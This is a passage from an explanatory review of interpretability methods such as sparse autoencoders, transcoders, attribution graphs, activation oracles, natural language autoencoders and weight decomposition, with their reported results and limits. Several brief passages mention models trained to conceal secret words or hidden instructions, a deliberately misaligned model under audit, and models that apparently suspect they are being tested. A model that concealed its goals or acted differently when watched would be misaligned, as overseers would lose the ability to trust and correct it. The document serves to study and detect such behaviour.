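Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. Suppose a network represents dogs as (1, 0.3) and cats as (1, −0.3), where the first axis is the shared "animal" part. A dictionary with one direction will represent "animal" but not the difference between dogs and cats. A dictionary with two can represent "dog" and "cat" exactly, with a single latent of about 1.04 for each. Keeping "animal" and adding directions for the differences would need latents of 1 and 0.3, which incur a larger sparsity penalty. So "animal" disappears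 from the larger dictionary, although the network has not changed. If the candidate features change whenever the dictionary grows, the analyst has no reason to treat any one list as the network's own parts.

### What a good reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually measure the unexplained residue with explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a high value means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They made artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. All four kinds of autoencoder they tested reached an explained variance of 0.71. Three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered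 43 per cent.

When every feature was equally common, the best kind recovered 99.9 per cent of them. It uses a fixed number of latents for each input, which Korznikov and colleagues think leaves less room for alternative solutions. The method can work under favourable conditions, but an analyst looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour should not expect a good overall reconstruction to include it.

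For real language models, which come with no list of true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose directions or encoders they had restricted to random values. These are the scores for one common design:

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well written descriptions predict when latents are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
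| How well individual latents match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely edits change one attribute | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are not entirely random. The one that came closest on the first two measures could learn a good deal, because each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. A direction that started at right angles to a real feature could reach an overlap of 0.6 with it. But the more tightly restricted baselines also remained competitive. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, which does not rule out that some have.

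The descriptions of latents need to be checked separately. An autoencoder can have millions of latents, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out, so a language model usually writes a description of each one from the inputs that activate it most. Researchers score the description by how well it predicts when the latent is active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this score cannot distinguish what a direction does from something that merely occurs alongside it. A latent described as "legal language" might respond only to long sentences, and no one would notice the error until they tested the latent on long sentences from non-legal text.

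### From features to influences

An autoencoder lists features at one layer but doesn't show how they lead to features at the next. Researchers use a transcoder for that. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* defines a transcoder as a wider, sparsely active approximation of one of a transformer's feed-forward blocks. The transcoder learns to predict the block's output from the block's input, so its features stand in for a step of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature is computed from the input to one block and contributes to the output of that block and every later one.

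Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result of tracing one prompt is an attribution graph, which researchers build as follows:

1. Train the transcoder on a large amount of text until its outputs are close to those of the original blocks.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and the transcoder's remaining error at each block.
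3. Build a replacement model that uses the transcoder's features in place of the blocks. Keep the recorded attention patterns fixed and add the errors back as "error nodes", so that the replacement gives the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the minor contributions and group features with similar meanings.

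The fourth step is simple because the contributions add up once the attention patterns and certain scaling factors are fixed. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), while a later "say Austin" feature reads along (1, 0.5). The inner product of the two directions is 1, so "Texas" contributes 2 × 1 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total is 3.5. The error node, which represents what the transcoder cannot explain, then supplies a seventh of the input to "say Austin". When error nodes account for much of the influence, much of the behaviour remains unexplained.

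The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested such a graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". When they suppressed the "Texas" features inside the original model and activated "California" features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best available standard, because the original model's answer could have contradicted the explanation, but they add that the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder.

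Some successful interventions are uninformative. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They regard effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

### Planning a rhyme

In one case from the same study, the graph showed something that the output alone could not. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Judging by this output, the model could have written most of the second line without considering the rhyme until the last word.

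The graph instead traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which then contributed to the final word. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated one for "green", repeating the test at different positions in the text. The intervention changed the final word only when they applied it at the line break.

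Features for planned words appeared in about half of the poems investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, so missing features don't show that a model has no plan.

The graph can also have the wrong structure. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network with a known mechanism. Suppose feature A activates B, which activates C. Because a cross-layer feature can write to every later block, A can supply C's contribution directly, without B. The output stays the same, and the penalty on active features favours this version because it uses fewer of them. The resulting graph shows one step instead of the network's two. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied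 very different circuits for the same behaviour. Comparing the two types is a useful check before relying on the number or order of steps in a graph.

### Activation oracles

Autoencoders and transcoders leave the analyst with many features to interpret. A language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations produces sentences instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds:

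- questions about the instructions a model had received
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive
- requests to predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and the researchers add the activations at those symbols using the formula

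h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation under study, and the bars denote length. This works like concept injection at a strength of 1, and the scaling allows the oracle to read activations of any size.

An oracle might reconstruct the input text and answer from that, so Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested it on information that was absent from the text. One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent, against 52 per cent. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's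 name. It identified details such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time in the open models, and 35 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These results show that an oracle can recover knowledge stored in a model's weights, but most of its answers were wrong on two of the three tests. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little basis for doing so. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also reports that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

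An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An analyst can check an oracle by asking the same question about activations that should and should not contain the answer, and by comparing its answers with a probe's where labels exist.

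### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement by using ordinary text as the code in an autoencoder. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

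loss = average of ‖h − R(t)‖²

where h is the original activation, t is the description, and R(t) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a better reconstruction.

This loss does not require the description to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The initial training gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

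They returned to the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's own activation at the line break, and the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the claim that the model had planned a word by that point. But the description also mentioned a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

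The method has helped researchers find faulty training examples. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such examples.

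Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an investigator had to discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved strangely. The investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and under 3 per cent without it.

### Plausible inventions

Natural language autoencoders tend to make up details that fit the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the description may name a source that the text never mentions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four autoencoders released by Anthropic. In one check, a language model answered questions about the original text using only the description. Another check compared each claim in the description with the text.

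| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description of an activation can be very informative even when most of its claims are false or unsupported. For a text about a man whose surname was Grizzell, one description gave Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. All three are wrong, but two are close enough to the right name to help identify the activation.

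The last column probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's internal state. A correct statement that the model plans to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared in the text. Invented names and quotations are still errors, though, and claims about hidden reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text.

Šekrst and Geld explain that reconstruction permits such errors because a description has to identify an activation, not explain it. Suppose the verbaliser mentioned the same invented king whenever a text concerned a certain Korean dynasty. The reconstructor would learn to associate that king with the dynasty, and the reconstruction would be just as good as if the claim were true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar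 method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbaliser was encoding information in its choice of words rather than in their meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so such a code is unlikely. This does not rule out the problem with the invented king, because an accurate paraphrase or translation would still mention him.

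They recommend trusting broad themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words, because both kinds of claim were more often true in their tests. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so deletion is an unreliable way to check a single claim.

More training does not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that descriptions became less useful for some tasks, such as identifying the historical period of a book, after the first hundred training steps. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy for a short time at the end of training. When they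 used the same reward throughout, the descriptions became vague.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the remaining two average to zero, just as all four do, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbaliser isn't rewarded for the description. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. The description "horizontal" then helps it do so. Flow-NLA limited the growth of unsupported claims, but it still doesn't reward truth directly.

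### Comparisons with simpler methods

The hardest test so far measured whether these tools help to explain ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising responses in real conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that called `randomNum(10, 2)`. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

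An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could see the conversation and, in some conditions, could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. This held for both of the models investigated and for agents built on models from three different companies. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

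This seems to conflict with the successes on secret words and hidden motives. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues explain that special training often leaves traces of a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an analyst can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt and doesn't stand out. The comparison also favours the agent without tools because the cause was already visible in the conversation. It is less informative about causes that can't be isolated by editing the prompt, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

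Natural language autoencoders provide suggestive evidence that models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic reduced the signs, as one would expect. Šekrst and Geld object that the measurements would change in the same way if a model represented only that a prompt looks artificial, without believing that it is a test.

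The value of examining activations also depends on how strong the simpler method is. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to infer an author's age, an author's native language and the historical period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. An analyst studying a small model may therefore learn more by giving the text to a stronger model than by examining the small model's activations. This isn't possible when the model under study is already the strongest available.

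Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the rhyme and the switch to Russian. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. This weakens the argument that researchers needed the tool to think of the explanations, though a list of guesses does not show which guess is right.

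### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic still develops and uses these methods. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and presents a new variant. The company has used natural language autoencoders in audits of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, but says it tries to confirm their findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. It also thinks they take too much computation to run on every word of a long conversation. Attribution graphs have wider support. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features.

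Goodfire, an interpretability company, has also published one of the more fundamental criticisms of transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whose core team work there, credit transcoders with significant advances in understanding what networks represent. But they object that a transcoder imitates the network with functions of a different form, which makes it hard to connect a feature to the weights that do the computing. An engineer who has found a faulty step in an attribution graph still doesn't know which weights to edit, and has little basis for predicting how the mechanism will behave on unfamiliar inputs. They also found more feature splitting in transcoders than in their own method, which divides the weights.

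Karvonen, Ong and colleagues leave open why the tools' output so seldom included a cause. The causal link may be in the activations, in which case better tools could find it. Or activations may be incomplete evidence about causes, because they record what a network computed for one input, while the weights determine what it would compute for another.

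## Finding parts in the weights

A complete record of a network's activations may not reveal its mechanism. For example, the identity matrix and the matrix of halves from Kashtan and colleagues' model give the same outputs whenever their two inputs are equal. If the record contained only equal inputs, no probe or autoencoder trained on it could distinguish the two matrices, and a transcoder fitted to it could reproduce the wrong mechanism.

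Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. The version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026 explicitly assumes that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. They write that a network without this property would not be modular and could not be decomposed into separable functional units.

### Dividing a small matrix by hand

Suppose one layer of a network computes:

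- output 1 = 3 × input 1 + 1 × input 2
- output 2 = 1 × input 1 + 3 × input 2

Suppose also that its inputs are always multiples of either (1, 1) or (1, −1). The method looks for rank-one pieces, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes the result along another. Two such pieces add up to this layer:

- piece A adds 2 × (input 1 + input 2) to both outputs
- piece B adds (input 1 − input 2) to output 1 and subtracts it from output 2

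For the input (1, 1), the output is (4, 4), which comes entirely from A because the difference B reads is zero. For (1, −1), the output is (2, −2), which comes entirely from B. Each of these inputs therefore needs only one piece. One could also divide the layer into one piece for the first coordinate and one for the second, but then both inputs would need both pieces.

A division of the weights can use few pieces by memorising answers, so using few pieces is not enough. Suppose a layer is divided into three pieces, F, G and R. F adds 4 × input 1 to both outputs. G adds 2 × input 1 to output 1 and subtracts the same amount from output 2. R is the rest of the layer.

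| Piece | Contribution for (1, 1) | Contribution for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| F | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| G | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| R | (−2, 2) | (−4, −4) |
| Sum | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |

F alone gives the right answer for the first input and G alone gives it for the second, so this division also needs one piece per input. It passes a test that removes all the other pieces at once, but for (1, 1), removing R and keeping G gives the wrong answer, (6, 2). With A and B, keeping, removing or shrinking the unneeded piece has no effect.

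The method of searching for the damaging combination also matters. Multiplying G and R each by a random fraction between 0 and 1 gives an average squared error of 1.33 for (1, 1), while the worst choice of fractions gives 8.

### The full procedure

Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same tests to every weight matrix of a network at once. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition.

1. Write each matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder, W = Σ u v^T + Δ, where v is a piece's read direction and u its write direction. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, so that the pieces can capture mechanisms that work on features in superposition.
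2. Train a second network to estimate, from the first network's activations, how much each piece matters at each token. The estimate g lies between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by g + (1 − g) × r, where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays whole, while a piece with g = 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. The remainder always has g = 0.
4. Choose the values of r at random, and also by gradient ascent, which searches for the values that damage the network's predictions most.
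5. Adjust the pieces and the second network to reduce the loss. The original weights never change.

The loss has five terms, shown here with the weightings from the main experiment:

loss = 0.5 × (error under the most damaging r found) + 0.5 × (error under random r) + 0.0002 × (importance) + 0.0001 × (frequency) + 10⁷ × (mean square of the remainder)

Both errors use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the altered network's next-token probabilities are from the original's, and it is zero when they are identical. The last weighting is so large because the remainder is tiny, with a mean square of 0.0000024 by the end of training.

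The importance term is the sum of g^p over all the pieces, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at first but 0.40 at the end, which pushes small values towards zero.

The frequency term discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Some early pieces did one job when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. If s is the number of tokens in a batch that need a piece, the penalty for that piece is s × log₂(1 + s), divided by the number of tokens in the batch. Before that division, one piece needed 8 times has a penalty of 25.4, while two pieces needed 4 times each have a combined penalty of 18.6, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty.

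The method has two predecessors from 2025. Braun and colleagues proposed dividing a network's weights into sparsely used pieces that sum to the original weights. Each piece was as large as the whole network, which limited the method to toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then introduced rank-one pieces, the learned estimate of importance and random ablation. The 2026 version added the adversary and the frequency term. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, an adversary applied after training could find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that made the decomposition's predictions worse than random guessing.

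### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The method was tested on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. It divided the model's 24 weight matrices into pieces, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. The procedure had room for 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000. An average token needed 205 of those used, or 2.1 per cent. That is about nine per matrix, although each matrix has a rank of up to 768.

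The table gives the network's prediction loss under several treatments. The last column shows how much of its original training the network needed to reach the same loss.

| What remains in the network | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
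| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.94 is only 0.23 above 2.71, but the original network had already reached 2.94 after 12 per cent of its training. The pieces marked as needed provide the basic ability to predict text, while much of what the network learned later depends on small contributions from the other pieces.

The decomposition is also vulnerable to a long adversarial search. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions had been destroyed.

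Bushnaq and colleagues do not aim for complete robustness, because superposition makes it unattainable even for a correct division. Suppose 100 unused mechanisms each add a little interference to some activation, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. Together they cancel out, but if an adversary removes only the negative half, the remaining interference adds up to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues give no rule for how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking whether anyone would realistically perform the ablations that cause trouble.

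Encouragingly, the number of pieces in use barely changed when the number available varied by a factor of eight, whereas the number of features in a transcoder increased as it grew.

### Computations spread over several attention heads

An attention head sets its attention pattern by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. Most of the query and key pieces in this network's second layer have substantial weight in several heads, although researchers usually treat the head as the unit of analysis.

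The most active query piece there matters on 97 per cent of tokens, and the key piece it usually pairs with matters on nearly all of them. Together they direct attention to the preceding few words. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them strongly. Someone who studied only the head with the clearest "previous word" pattern would therefore have found only part of the mechanism.

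The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, which directs attention to the last boundary in the text. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases like "there is", though not very precisely, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

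### Which pieces predict "her"

The network gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To find the pieces responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues held the pieces fixed and re-estimated their importance for this prediction alone. The procedure kept 150 pieces with the adversary switched on, but only six without any test of partial ablations.

| Treatment of the other pieces | "Her" with 6 pieces kept | "Her" with 150 pieces kept |
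|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Strengths chosen by an adversary | under 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female forward to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other responds to the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun. The corresponding six pieces for "The prince lost his crown" predict "his" even when given the sentence about the princess, which suggests that the network defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

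But the six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole network does, which suggests that they leave out computations favouring other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same flaw affects much of the research on circuits, which typically tests a circuit by removing everything else in one particular way. Even the larger circuit is incomplete, since the adversary still lowers its prediction.

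In a second case, the network used 158 pieces to predict the closing angle bracket in `< u , v >`. Removing two of them cut the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.046 and made other closing marks, such as a round bracket, more likely. The network still predicted a closing mark, but no longer the matching one.

These traces record how strongly one piece influences another on one prompt, but not the function that connects the two pieces, so nobody could compute the network's output from the trace alone. Pieces also interact through nonlinear neurons, and the paper has only preliminary results on how complicated those interactions are.

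### Changing the behaviour by hand

An engineer can edit a piece by changing its write direction, without retraining the layer. In the small layer above, if piece B instead adds its difference only to output 2, the output for (1, −1) changes from (2, −2) to (0, 2), and the output for (1, 1) stays at (4, 4).

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They found six pieces in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited network tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

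The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers chose the task because the network had pieces devoted to it, so the result shows that such an edit is possible, not that it is usually the best method.

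### Decomposing only what one needs

Decomposing a whole network takes a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that process chosen inputs. Training on those inputs alone does not work. In the small layer, for example, the memorising piece F would perfectly explain (1, 1) if that were the only input of interest, but removing F would also change the output for (1, −1).

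They therefore train on the chosen inputs and ordinary text together. On the chosen inputs, the adversary can remove the remainder, so the pieces have to be sufficient without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays in place and computes whatever the pieces do not, but any piece needed there still adds to the loss. This discourages pieces that interfere with unrelated inputs.

From the same four-layer network, they extracted the pieces that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A network made of only these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other language they tried.

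They also decomposed how a 12-layer network completes two common lines of Python, `import numpy as np` and `import pandas as pd`. They chose two pairs of pieces, with one piece in each pair specific to the numpy line and the other to the pandas line, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The network then completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is stronger evidence than a successful ablation, because the training had never optimised the pieces to work when rewired.

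Short memorised phrases are an easy case, however. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn about backup mechanisms. If a network can do the same job in two ways, the pieces for one may be enough to reproduce the output, and the other may go unnoticed in the remainder.

### Using activations to fix the division

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) takes a different approach to larger models. It trains a sparse autoencoder together with a set of rank-one pieces, one for each latent, and each piece is active only when its latent is. The pieces are trained to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than the network's final predictions, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers.

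They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | Activation-based pieces | Adversarial pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

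On the two larger models, the adversarial method did no better than chance, or barely better. Edits gave a similar result. In Qwen3 8B, removing the adversarial pieces linked to a chosen feature was 0.9 times as selective as removing random pieces, compared with 6.7 times for the activation-based pieces.

This comparison favours the new method in one respect, because none of the measures tests whether unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that they be removable in this way because it had mixed or negative effects on those measures. Their pieces are easier to name and edit, but could contain contributions that cancel, like those of G and R. The division also depends on the autoencoder, whose features can change when its dictionary grows. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their own formulation, so dividing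 activations and dividing weights are less distinct than critics of transcoders suggest.

### Does a network use only some of its parts?

The evidence for the premise is that reasonable predictions are possible with only 205 pieces per token. The low count alone does not support the premise, because the loss rewards a low count.

Suppose the small layer received arbitrary mixtures, such as (3, 1). Piece A would contribute (8, 8) and piece B (2, −2), so every input would need both. The division into A and B would then be no more economical than the division by inputs, or than countless others, and the method would have no reason to prefer it. In a real network, this failure would appear in at least one of three ways:

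- The number of pieces needed per token would stay near the rank of the matrices, or the predictions would collapse when the loss forced it down.
- An adversary would easily find damaging combinations of the pieces marked as unneeded.
- Training from different random starting points would produce different divisions.

The four-layer network does not show the first symptom but partly shows the others. The adversary succeeds if it searches for long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition from different starting points and matched each piece's directions with the most similar ones from another run. The average similarity was about 0.5, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and untrained pieces score 0.13. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful divisions instead of a single correct one.

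The premise therefore seems to hold approximately for this network. Most of the computation at a token passes through a small share of the pieces, and the rest matter a little. It is unclear whether the premise holds for larger models, because the poor results on Gemma and Qwen could mean that it fails there or only that the optimisation failed. Running the method on a network of the same size as these models, whose division into pieces is already known, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

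A network could have separable parts even if the method clearly failed to find them. The greenhouse network needs both its fan and its heater directions on almost every day, so a method that rewards occasional use is unlikely to find them, yet each function can be removed without harming the other. Bushnaq and colleagues go too far when they say that such a network could not be decomposed, because the failure would be specific to a search for parts that are used at different times.

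### Training a network with few connections

One can train a new network to be easier to divide, rather than dividing a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This method strictly limits the number of connections, whereas the evolutionary simulations of Clune and colleagues only penalised them.

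They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks while every other node stayed fixed at its average value. A node is a single neuron or a similarly small unit, and an edge is one nonzero weight. At equal overall ability, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models without the limit). The search used individual units in both kinds of model, so a dense model that divides cleanly along directions combining many units would still seem to need large circuits.

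One circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that a token opens a quotation, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues inferred that the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat, because extra tokens lower the average. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens averages 0.05, while a flat list with one in 10 tokens averages 0.1.

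The complete model also made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also led the sparse model to close a flat list twice, as expected from the circuit. These are successful predictions about unfamiliar inputs, which Sharkey and colleagues ask of an explanation.

Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. But fixing everything outside the circuit at its average is a weaker test than adversarial ablation, and they acknowledge that it measures faithfulness imperfectly. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

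Single weights can also be meaningful in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that an automated procedure found an interpretable rule for up to 20 to 30 per cent of the nonzero weights with a large effect on predictions, compared with 0 to 3 per cent in dense models.

### What sparsity costs, and how to link back

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. At a fixed model size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and improves the predictions. Barez and colleagues see this as a possible way to make models both capable and interpretable. Gao and colleagues are less hopeful about their own method. They had difficulty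 going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that such networks will never approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also say that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

A sparse model could still help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the sparse and dense models before every attention and feed-forward block. Training also required a run that starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other to match the dense model's predictions.

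To test the link, they gave both models a string that began with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for a single quote and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to a signal for lines that should end in a colon also had the intended effect, but more weakly.

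These two edits show that the dense model uses information corresponding to the sparse model's signals. They do not show that it computes that information the same way, since a bridge can match two networks' intermediate results even if the steps between them differ. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusals, but their experiments so far cover only simple Python.

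## Analysing a system that has no identifiable parts

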